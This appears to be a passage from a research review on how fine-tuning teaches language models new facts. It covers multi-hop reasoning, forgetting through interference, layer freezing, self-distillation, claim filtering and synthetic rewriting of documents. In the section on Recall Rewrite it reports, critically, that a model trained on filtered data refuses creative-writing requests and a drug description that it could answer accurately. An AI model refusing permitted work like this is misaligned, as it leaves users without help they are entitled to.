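The patch adds no information from outside the model, so if it produces the right answer, the model must already have had the information it needed. For Qwen 2.5 7B, patching raised accuracy on chained questions from 0.124 to 0.504. The most useful patches moved representations from early or late layers into the middle ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores new facts where direct recall can use them, but that these facts don't reach the middle layers, which carry out multi-step reasoning.

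They also trained separate copies of the models, each on only the facts behind a single question, and repeated the scan during training to see how this develops. Patching rarely helped before a copy had memorised its facts. Around the time it could recite them, some patches began to work, and the set of working layer pairs then grew. In some runs the set grew until the model could answer the chained question without a patch, but in others it stopped growing before that point and the model never answered the question correctly.

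In 63% of the Qwen 2.5 7B runs that eventually succeeded, at least one patch already fully restored the answer at the point of memorisation. The unpatched model could answer at that point in only 5% of these runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 73% and 12%.

### Why learning stops, and one attempt to prolong it

With LoRA, copies of Qwen 2.5 1.5B needed about 11 passes to memorise their facts. The third or so that learned to answer the chained question needed about 17. The loss offers a reason for both the delay and the failures. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to that token's score is

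p − 1

Suppose p has reached 0.6. The model now recites the fact correctly, because no other token can be more probable, but the slope is still −0.4, so training keeps changing the weights. By the time p reaches 0.999, the slope is −0.001 and the weights have almost stopped changing. Between those two points, the fact may spread to layers where reasoning can use it. After that, training doesn't spread it further, because the training set contains only direct questions, which the model already answers perfectly.

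Dai and colleagues tried to prolong the process by adding a second term to the loss:

L = L(answer) + λ · ‖h(middle) − h(late)‖² / ‖h(late)‖²

Here h is the representation of the entity at a middle or late layer, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The term pulls the middle layer's representation towards the late layer's, and it can keep doing so after the model has memorised every answer. It needs no chained questions in the training data and no patching afterwards.

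| Model | Chained questions, ordinary fine-tuning | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

Direct recall stayed at about 98% or higher. The gain appeared in all 12 pairs of runs, but even the best of these models got more than 80% of the chained questions wrong.

A pilot result also raises doubts about why the method works. In Qwen 2.5 3B, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 gave an accuracy of 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 gave 15.9%, compared with 10.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. If the main problem were that facts are stored too late in the network, reversing the direction should change accuracy by more than 0.6 percentage points. The result doesn't contradict the broader idea that facts fail to reach the middle layers, since early layers were also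 good sources in the patching experiments.

### How much the best patch shows

A user couldn't get the score of 0.504 from the model. Dai and colleagues counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers produced the right answer, which they could know only by checking against the correct answer. Qwen 2.5 3B has 36 layers, so it got 1,296 tries at each question, and some could be right by chance. For example, if a patch made the model give one of 500 memorised answers at random, 100 independent tries would include the right one about 18% of the time.

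A control that inserted the representation of an entity from an unrelated question raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score only to 0.194, but it moved representations only between matching layers, so it had far fewer chances to succeed. A test of different positions in the question is more convincing. In about 500 runs where Qwen 2.5 7B had memorised its facts but never learned to chain them, patching the entity's own tokens recovered 64% of the answers, while patching a random position recovered 14%. If both searches covered the same layer pairs, chance can't explain most of the effect.

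Patching may also help by giving the model extra computation, because moving a representation from a late layer back to a middle one sends it through the layers in between a second time. Without patching, the model may have run out of layers before it could look up the second fact. Extra computation can't be the full explanation, though, because moving early representations forwards, which skips layers, also worked.

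The score for writing out the steps is easier to interpret, because asking for them doesn't require knowing the answer. Writing out the steps raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 0.124 to 0.390, about 70% of the gain from the best patch. That may be an underestimate, because responses without the label "Answer:" counted as wrong. Once the model has written "IGFBP3", the rest of the problem is a direct question that it has memorised. For the 7-billion-parameter model, then, much of the missing performance comes from having to answer at once. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained much less from writing out the steps.

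Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found an even sharper contrast in models including GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the models on 693 pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a question that chained the two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, answered both with and without written steps. On the other 243 pairs, the models recalled the individual facts and mostly chained them well in writing, but despite this practice they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

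Balesni and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by controlling where Llama 3 8B stored the facts. The model can use the first fact to look up the second only if it retrieves the first in an earlier layer than the second, so they trained the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones. The model's performance at chaining the two facts stayed close to chance.

This counts against the simplest version of the layer explanation, in which the facts only need to be in the right order. But training in stages also weakened recall of the individual facts, and Balesni and colleagues may not have chosen the best layers for chaining. They suggest instead that the problem arises because the model learns "Hay" as an output in one fact and as an input in the other, and the representation that produces the name may not work for looking up a fact about it. That would also explain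 why a representation becomes more useful when a patch moves it to another layer.

### How well models chain older facts

The gap between 99.6% on recall and 12% on chained questions may not be specific to new facts, because a model may also be poor at chaining the facts it learned in pre-training. Dai and colleagues don't report how well their models chain those earlier facts.

Balesni and colleagues come closest to providing it. They trained separate copies of Llama 3 8B on sets of around 20 new facts about fictional people, such as their favorite programming languages, and relied on pre-training for the second fact in each chain, such as who created the language. On average, the copies recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. Without writing out intermediate steps, they answered roughly 20% of the chained questions. That is still at most about 31% of the questions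 for which they could recall the second fact.

So a newly trained fact can take part in reasoning, at least when the other fact is an old one, but combining two new facts from separate documents failed completely. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning always stores facts where reasoning can't use them, and Balesni and colleagues say they can't explain it. Models could combine two new facts to some extent when both appeared in the same training document, possibly because the first entity then helps predict the final answer directly.

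Newer and larger models do better when both facts come from pre-training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* used questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones correctly, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Combining facts without writing out the steps is therefore hard even for capable models that learned those facts in pre-training. So part of the difficulty of reasoning with fine-tuned facts is a general weakness, which writing out the intermediate step largely removes.

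### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Models can also fail to recall stored facts when asked for them directly, without having to chain facts together. How often this happens depends on the size of the model. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemma 3 1B had failed to store 85% of the Wikipedia facts, so most of its errors came from missing information. The 27-billion-parameter version had failed to store 23% of the facts, and without reasoning it failed to recall another 40% that it had stored. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the facts, and recall was a much bigger problem for them than missing facts.

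Rare facts are especially hard to recall, even when a model has stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. A fact that appears a few times in a fine-tuning set is probably more like the rare ones, although these figures are for facts learned in pre-training and may not carry over to fine-tuning.

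Reasoning recovers many of these facts even when the question doesn't need step-by-step working. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the stored facts were the same in both conditions. They asked each question up to 100 times and measured how often at least one answer was right. Reasoning raised this rate for every model on both sets of questions tested, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3 32B on one set. The advantage often widened as the number of tries grew, whereas it should have shrunk if reasoning only made likely answers more likely.

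Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single try rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. More filler helped up to a point, but on the first set performance declined once the filler was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

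The rest of the benefit of reasoning comes from recalling related facts. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it had to answer immediately, but got it right when it could first list the kings in order. It also answered correctly with reasoning switched off when Gekhman and colleagues put the other facts from that list into the prompt, leaving out the answer. Across the two datasets, supplying such related facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

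Recalling facts this way is less accurate when the related facts are wrong. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of the answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which exaggerates the difference, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

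*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't reason as well as they can by default when a question calls for recall, and that reinforcement learning on factual questions can teach them to reason better on such questions.

These results also suggest that some facts SliCK classes as "Unknown" may be stored and recoverable with the right lead-in. In SliCK, a model has 170 chances to answer, but it always answers directly, without reasoning first. If a model learns these stored facts more quickly in fine-tuning than facts it has never seen, experiments that mix the two will make fine-tuning look better at adding knowledge than it is.

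## Whether learning the task can be separated from learning the facts

Developers often want a model to learn how to answer without learning the facts in its instruction data, especially since Gekhman and colleagues found that fitting unknown facts makes a model worse at recalling facts it already knew. If a model learns the task and the facts at different times, or in different weights, developers could keep what it learned about the task and leave out the facts.

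### Known, unknown and held-out facts

The main study of this question is *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, in which Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 16,000 short questions. Half were about facts classed as HighlyKnown under SliCK, and half were about facts classed as Unknown. The questions covered four relations, such as which country a place is in and what language a work is in. The researchers held out another set of HighlyKnown facts about the same relations from training.

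As before, accuracy on the known training facts measures how well the model has learned the task, and accuracy on the unknown ones measures how many new facts it has learned. Accuracy on the held-out facts measures how much of its old knowledge it can still produce.

In the first one or two passes, the model became nearly perfect on the known training facts, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points. The fall stopped once the model had learned them. As in the original experiment, long training on known facts alone did little harm, with held-out accuracy staying at about 96%. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same two phases and ended 11 to 12 points below copies trained only on known facts.

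If a developer stopped training after a pass or two over the data, the model would therefore learn the task but few of the facts. That works for short answers, which are about the easiest format to learn. But Ren, Wang and colleagues found that long reasoning generalised to other subjects only after repeated passes, so stopping early can also leave part of the task unlearned.

### Training only some of the layers

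The two kinds of learning also depended on different weights. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Earlier research had linked the feed-forward layers to stored facts. Kaplan and colleagues froze some of the weights, trained the rest on the same mixture of facts, and measured accuracy on each set.

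| Weights trained | Known facts | Unknown facts | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.780 |
| Feed-forward layers | 0.997 | 0.941 | 0.782 |
| Feed-forward input matrices only | 0.977 | 0.242 | 0.883 |
| Feed-forward output matrix only | 0.956 | 0.086 | 0.918 |
| Attention layers | 0.946 | 0.010 | 0.931 |
| All layers, no unknown facts in the data | 0.999 | – | 0.958 |

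When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned most of the task but about 1% of the new facts, and it kept nearly all the old ones. This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn a task from examples without learning the facts in them.

The number of trainable weights doesn't explain the result. LoRA adapters on all layers train fewer weights than the attention layers contain, yet they learned about 95% of the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell to between 0.81 and 0.83. But attention layers can store facts. Tan and colleagues trained adapters on attention layers alone to memorise about 2 bits per parameter.

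In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all the attention weights and freezing the rest of the network no longer prevented the damage, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train just one matrix in each attention layer. Restricting training makes new facts much harder to learn and the task only slightly harder, and a larger model needs a tighter restriction. So there probably isn't one part of the network for tasks and another for facts.

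The idea of freezing part of the model came from research on skills. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) taught image-reading models five skills, including counting, identifying birds and telling the time. Training the whole language model raised scores on these skills by 31.8 points but lowered scores on eight other benchmarks by 23.3. Training only the attention layers raised the skill scores by 24.9 points and lowered the other scores by 0.6.

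Training only the feed-forward input matrices improved performance by 30.5 points, almost as much as training everything. In the experiment on facts, the same restriction let the model learn only 24% of the unknown facts. The models and tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the contrast is what one would expect if learning skills takes much smaller changes to the network than learning a long list of facts.

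### Three explanations for the lost facts

A model that learns that one place is in Greece can forget that another is in Italy. One proposed explanation is that the model learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested this in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder's report of the talk, a model that already knows the genre of Star Wars learns to say what it knows when it is trained on the answer "Sci-Fi". But if it has never encountered the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on the answer "Solo" teaches it to answer without knowing.

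Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argued that a model trained on a question paired with an answer it doesn't know might simply memorise the pair, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. If it generalises from the pair instead, it learns to make things up. Readers of the post objected that training all the weights could also teach the model the new fact, so it would know the answer it gives. One reader pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which models with supervised fine-tuning made things up less often than their base models.

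Another possibility is that the model runs out of capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, showed that this can happen. They pre-trained models with 6 million parameters on English and Spanish, then tuned them on Spanish while penalising changes to their predictions on text the models had generated themselves. A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little spare capacity, and every improvement in Spanish made it worse at English.

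Commercial models vary widely on this measure, with about 170 pre-training tokens per parameter for Olmo 3 32B and about 3,700 for SmolLM3. It isn't clear at what ratio a model of that size reaches its capacity, but small models with very long pre-training are the most likely to have this problem.

The remaining explanation is interference. The model represents similar subjects in similar ways, so changing the weights to teach it about one subject also affects its answers about similar ones.

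These explanations lead to different predictions. If the cause is a general habit of guessing, any unknown facts should do damage, whatever the subjects are called. If the cause is lack of room, the damage should grow with the number of facts. If the cause is interference, the damage should depend on how closely the new subjects resemble the old ones.

### Invented names and random identifiers

To test these predictions, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The researchers also made two intermediate versions by replacing one or two pieces of the invented names with pieces of identifiers. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts. The similarity column compares the untuned model's internal representations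 of the new names with those of real cities (1 would mean they point in the same direction).

| Names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities | Drop in held-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Invented names, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Invented names, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Invented names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million facts, the drop was almost 40 points for the invented names and about 4 for the identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Replacing the countries with invented countries or random codes made little difference.

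Limited storage capacity is a poor explanation, at least for this model. With about 200 possible countries, a million assignments contain about 7.6 million bits of information, and at 2 bits per parameter the model could store 3 billion bits.

The test also counts against a general habit of guessing, because the model knew nothing about the identifiers beforehand either. But a model might learn to guess only when a name looks like "Loc_" followed by random characters, and still recall facts about places with ordinary names. It would have more trouble separating the two if the new names looked real. The graded results in the table would fit this narrower habit about as well as they fit interference.

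Schulman's argument was also mainly about questions the model can't answer, whereas this experiment tested the model on questions it used to answer correctly. Interference could explain why a model loses old facts, even if it invents new ones out of a habit of guessing.

The evidence comes from one relation in one small model. Names built from pieces of real names are probably closer to real cities than most unfamiliar names in ordinary data are. In addition, few instruction datasets contain a million facts of the same type.

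### How one fact disturbs another

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference by treating the model's factual memory as a single matrix W. The model represents each subject x as a list of numbers, or vector, called its key, k(x). Each possible answer y also has a vector, u(y). Storing a fact adds the product of its answer vector and its key to the matrix:

W = Σ u(answer to x) k(x)ᵀ, summed over all stored subjects x

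To answer a question about x, the model computes a score for every candidate y and gives the answer with the highest score:

score(y, x) = u(y)ᵀ W k(x)

Suppose the model already knows that Milan is in Italy, and one training step teaches it that Bergadena is in Greece. With learning rate η, the step changes the matrix by

ΔW = η [u(Greece) − ū] k(Bergadena)ᵀ

where ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The same step changes the scores for Milan:

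change in score(y, Milan) = η ⟨u(y), u(Greece) − ū⟩ × ⟨k(Bergadena), k(Milan)⟩

The angle brackets denote the overlap between two vectors. The first factor is the push towards Greece, and the second determines how much of that push applies to Milan. If keys have length 1 and the step raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 1, an overlap of 0.7 raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.7. An identifier with an overlap of 0.1 would raise Milan's score by only 0.1.

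One such step is unlikely to matter, because Italy's score for Milan starts well ahead. But thousands of invented places push Milan's scores towards various countries. These pushes partly cancel, so their combined size grows roughly with the square root of

S = number of new facts × average squared overlap with Milan

The chance of forgetting Milan rises with S and with the learning rate. It falls as Italy's initial lead over the next country grows.

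Another result fits the prediction about the lead. Facts that the base model got right only with some prompts should have smaller leads, and ordinary tuning did lower accuracy more on those facts. In the small Qwen model, accuracy fell from its level before tuning by about 21 points on MaybeKnown facts, compared with 13 on HighlyKnown facts.

The formula correctly orders the four types of name in the table, but it fails on one comparison if we use the measured similarities as the overlaps. An average overlap of 0.45 makes S at least 200,000 for a million identifiers, while S can't exceed 10,000 for 10,000 invented names. The identifiers should therefore have caused the larger drop, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the invented names. Much of the measured similarity may come from something all subjects share, which need not affect individual facts in the same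 way.

### Hidden facts and eroded facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, separate the two parts. In their version of the memory, each key combines a vector μ that all subjects share with a vector e(x) specific to the subject:

k(x) = √α μ + √(1 − α) e(x)

Here α sets how much the subjects have in common. Early in fine-tuning, training on the new facts often shifts the shared part in one direction, which favors the new answers for every subject, old and new. The old facts are still stored, but the model can't produce them. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift interferes with them, so training removes it and the model can produce the old facts again. Meanwhile, the changes specific to individual subjects accumulate and slowly erode the stored facts.

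All three stages appeared when Palit and colleagues tuned OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people, whose employers, cities and languages were assigned at random. Recall of old facts collapsed before the model had learned almost any new ones, recovered as it learned them, and then declined slowly. When the new facts were about the manufacturers of real products, recall of old facts never recovered. A product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the shared push kept helping and training did not remove it.

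Removing the strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts in both cases. It also reduced recall of the new facts. But at the same accuracy on new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than a model with some of its training undone.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a still larger share of the loss was reversible. The researchers trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people and on questions about them, then on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then retrained the model for one pass on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The model answered about 96% correctly, even though the retraining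 contained none of those answers. It had therefore kept most of the facts and lost mainly the ability to use them in answering questions, which is closer to forgetting a task.

The losses in the experiment on known and unknown facts may be more permanent. The new and old facts in that experiment had the same kinds of answers, such as countries, and Palit and colleagues found that this overlap produces a slow, steady decline instead of a sudden collapse. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the representations of old subjects had shifted relative to one another. But they didn't try brief retraining, so it isn't known how many of the lost facts the model could have recovered.

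### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Freezing protects old facts by keeping new ones out. Self-distillation lets the model learn both. Kaplan and colleagues first tuned the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the answer format, and saved a copy. They then trained on all the facts with an extra term in the loss:

L = L(task) + λ KL(saved copy ‖ model)

The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the copy's on the training examples, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. With λ = 1, held-out accuracy fell only about 2 points from its peak, compared with about 15 in ordinary tuning. The model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% without the penalty.

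Methods that restrict the weights did much worse than self-distillation, which reached a final held-out accuracy of 0.908. Penalising distance from an earlier copy's weights gave 0.809, and the best LoRA setting gave 0.834. The formula suggests this is because a penalty on the size of a weight change treats all changes of that size alike, whether or not they affect the score for Milan, while a penalty on outputs acts directly on the scores of competing answers.

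In a further test, applying the penalty to only the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked almost as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. The protection seems to come from preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers.

Kaplan and colleagues then used both methods to tune Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples of ordinary instruction data from Alpaca. They used a larger model to compare the tuned models' responses to 200 instructions with reference responses. The factual test used held-out facts that the base model knew well.

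| Method | Responses preferred, after 4 passes | Held-out facts correct, after 5 passes |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Both methods kept most or all of the improvement in responses and ended with better factual scores than ordinary tuning. However, the factual test had only 229 questions, so ordinary tuning finished only about six questions below the untuned model. After three passes, ordinary tuning had scored 86.9%, the highest of any run. Realistic instruction tuning thus improved recall at first and reduced it only when training continued. The trial also didn't measure how many new facts each model learned, so it can't show whether training only the attention layers prevented the model from learning them.

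### Removing claims the model doesn't know

A more direct approach is to remove unfamiliar facts from the training data. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) selected whole examples that fit what the model already knew. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) instead checked each claim within a response, so they could keep the rest of the example.

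Their method, Recall Rewrite, has four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini splits the response into separate claims and marks those that depend on stored knowledge.
2. It writes five questions about each marked claim, and the base model answers each question twice.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
4. GPT-5 mini rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

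The researchers applied this to 3,468 English examples from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. For Qwen3 4B, about 21% of the knowledge-dependent claims were unknown. The experiment on known and unknown facts used 50%, so it probably exaggerates the damage from a typical dataset.

Some of the removed claims were true. One response correctly said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model always answered 27%, which is dark matter's share of all matter and energy, so the rewritten response left out the figure. Another response that correctly identified a Beatles song became a refusal because the base model kept attributing the lyrics to U2.

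Becker and colleagues then tuned Qwen3 4B on the original responses, on the rewritten ones, and on data from three other methods. They tested each model on 500 varied subjects and 500 biographies, and checked each claim against Google results or Wikipedia.

| Training responses | Varied subjects: refusals | True claims | Share true | Biographies: refusals | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
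| Original | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Written by the base model | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Written by the base model, then fact-checked | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Original, without low-probability claims | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite gave the most accurate answers but was the least informative. It refused to write half the biographies and made about half as many true claims as the model trained on the original responses. Most of the refusals were sensible. For 224 of the 252 people it refused to write about, fewer than 40% of the other model's claims were true. The model trained on the original responses described the Danish archer Maja Jager, for example, as a Swedish singer.

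Refusing the hardest questions also raises the share of true claims without improving any answer. For the 248 people whom both models described, about 49% of the ordinary model's claims were true, compared with 56% for Recall Rewrite. Better answers therefore account for roughly 8 of the 20 points in the table, and refusals for most of the rest. Removing low-probability claims improved accuracy less but lost almost no true claims, which may be preferable for many uses.

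Becker and colleagues also tested whether the unknown claims themselves were responsible. They made three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals but different proportions of known claims in the other responses. When all the knowledge-dependent claims in the training set were known, the model refused 214 biographies, and 51.8% of its claims were true. When half were known, it refused 13, and 39.5% of its claims were true. When none were known, it refused 4, and 39.1% of its claims were true. The number of claims per response also varied, but less than these results did.

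This is good evidence for Schulman's conjecture. All three models saw the same number of refusals, but only the first could learn to refuse when it didn't know the answer. The other two were also trained on confident answers they had no basis for, and they kept giving such answers about people they didn't know. Nearly all the benefit disappeared even when only half the training set was unknown to the model.

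The model trained on rewritten responses still learned the general tasks. It averaged 68.9 on tests of programming, mathematics, instruction-following and common misconceptions, compared with 69.8 for the ordinarily tuned model. It scored lower on instruction-following because it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. It also refused to describe the drug Lovenox, although the ordinarily tuned model made 21 claims about it, all true.

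Some of this excess caution came from faults in the rewriting. In seven cases, GPT-5 mini substituted a refusal for a response that contained no unknown claims, including the answer to a simple logic puzzle. Code made up a disproportionate share of the refusals. Developers can also teach caution without checking every claim. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Google included instruction data that encouraged hedging, refusal, and attributing information to the context, and that this improved factual scores without lowering others.

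Strict filtering may also make a model worse at recalling facts it has learned only weakly. When Kaplan and colleagues tuned their small Qwen model on HighlyKnown facts alone, its accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts fell from about 16% to under 5%. When the training data also included unknown facts, it fell only to about 14%.

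## Whether better training data close the gap

Filtering out unfamiliar facts doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn them, such as a company whose documents never appeared in pre-training. Plain training on documents works poorly, as Ovadia and colleagues found with news passages. Several groups have therefore redesigned the training data, and some of their models answer questions without retrieval almost as well as models that use it.

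### Practising questions before reading documents

Developers who update a model usually train it on new documents first and then tune it on questions and answers. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reversed the order. Documents pack many facts together, often without restating the subject. For example, the Wikipedia article on the film *Oppenheimer* names the editor in a sentence that doesn't mention the film. Jiang and colleagues suspected that a model would store such a sentence in a more useful form if it had already learned what people ask about films.

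"Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners" (Jiang et al., 2024) collected the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about 2023 and used language models to generate roughly five questions on each. It tested Llama 2 on questions about 256 film articles and used another 1,720 film articles and their questions as training examples. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

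| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Test articles | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All articles, then practice questions (the usual order) | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Practice questions, then test articles | 28.6 | 49.7 |
| All articles and practice questions mixed | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Practice questions with their articles, then test articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2 | 78.2 |

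Trained in the usual order, the smaller model saw the test articles ten times and could predict almost every token in them, but it answered only 30.3% of the questions correctly. Training on practice questions before the test articles raised this to 45.4%, and adding an extra round of questions at the very start raised it to 48.1%. None of the practice questions asked about a test film, so the model must have become better at storing or recalling the test articles.

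Forgetting doesn't explain the poor result in the usual order. When Jiang and colleagues mixed the test articles back in while tuning on questions, the score stayed at 30.2%. Practising on articles without questions didn't help either (26.9%). The order mattered even within the practice stage. The model scored 38.2% when three copies of each question came just before three copies of its article, and 27.2% when the questions came after. The difference shrank to under three points when the model cycled through all the material three times.

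Practice also transferred to other subjects. A 7-billion-parameter model that had practised on subjects other than film answered 36.9% of the film questions correctly, compared with 23.6% for a model trained on the same material in the usual order.

Instruction tuning can therefore help a model learn facts later, even if it adds few facts. However, the instruction data here were short factual questions, which by themselves raised the smaller model's score by only one point. Most of that model's gain came from training on questions together with articles that answer them. General instruction data seldom include that pairing, so an ordinary chat model probably benefits less. Training harder on the new documents added knowledge but also made the model lose more of what it had learned before.

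### Rewriting documents hundreds of times

A small collection of documents may state each fact only once, however well the model has prepared for it. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, used a language model to expand such a collection before training on it. Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps:

1. GPT-4 Turbo lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in a document.
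2. For each pair of entities, and for some groups of three, it rereads the document and writes a passage about how they are related.

A document with 50 entities has 1,225 pairs, so the text grows quickly. The method produced 455 million tokens from 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Yang and colleagues trained the Llama 3 8B base model on this text for two passes, and drew about a tenth of the batches from general web text to limit forgetting. They then asked the model 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about the books.

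Training on EntiGraph text raised the model's accuracy on questions about the books from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original books lowered accuracy, and paraphrases helped much less than the same amount of EntiGraph text. GPT-4's own knowledge of the books can't explain the whole gain, because GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without seeing them. Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, so each equal gain required multiplying the amount of text by the same factor.

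It may seem odd that rewriting helps at all, since it adds no information. Yang and colleagues explain it by treating the documents as a network of entities. If one sentence links A to B and another links B to C, a model that only memorises will learn those two links but not the link from A to C. A generated passage about A and C states it directly. After t passages, the share of pairs the model has learned is approximately

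accuracy(t) ≈ p + C × [1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ]

Here p is the share of pairs that the source links directly. C limits how much rewriting can add, and this limit depends on how many pairs are connected by a chain of links. The sum runs over groups of pairs, where μ(k) is the share of pairs in group k and aₖ is the chance that one passage covers a given pair in that group. Passages cover closely linked pairs early and distant ones late, so accuracy rises quickly, then slowly, then levels off.

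The formula fits the measured curve well, but a sum of this kind can fit many curves. Models have trouble chaining new facts, and the formula also suggests that rewriting avoids this problem because the facts are already chained in the generated text.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), the model generates its own strategies for studying each document, such as putting the events of a historical period on a timeline. It then applies each strategy separately to rewrite the document as training text. In a task-specific version, the prompt includes the kind of test to come, such as a trivia competition, and the model generates likely questions before it generates strategies.

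Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 4 billion words from each method of generating text. SimpleWikiQA has 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, and the FinanceBench questions in the table are about information in company filings.

| Training material | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
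| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 |

Adding more paraphrases stopped helping early, and the gains from generated questions levelled off later, but Active Reading was still improving results at 4 billion words. The generated questions and answers contained the answers to slightly more of the test questions than Active Reading's passages did. Active Reading's advantage seems to come from variety, since its passages about the same document shared much less wording with each other.

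Using a stronger model to write the training text didn't necessarily help. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.3 after training on its own text and 62.3 after training on text from the 70-billion-parameter version. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) compared generators of the same two sizes and found that the larger one helped more with generated documents than with question-answer pairs. *SPA* (2026) takes the same general approach as Yang and colleagues, using engineered prompts to expand a small collection.

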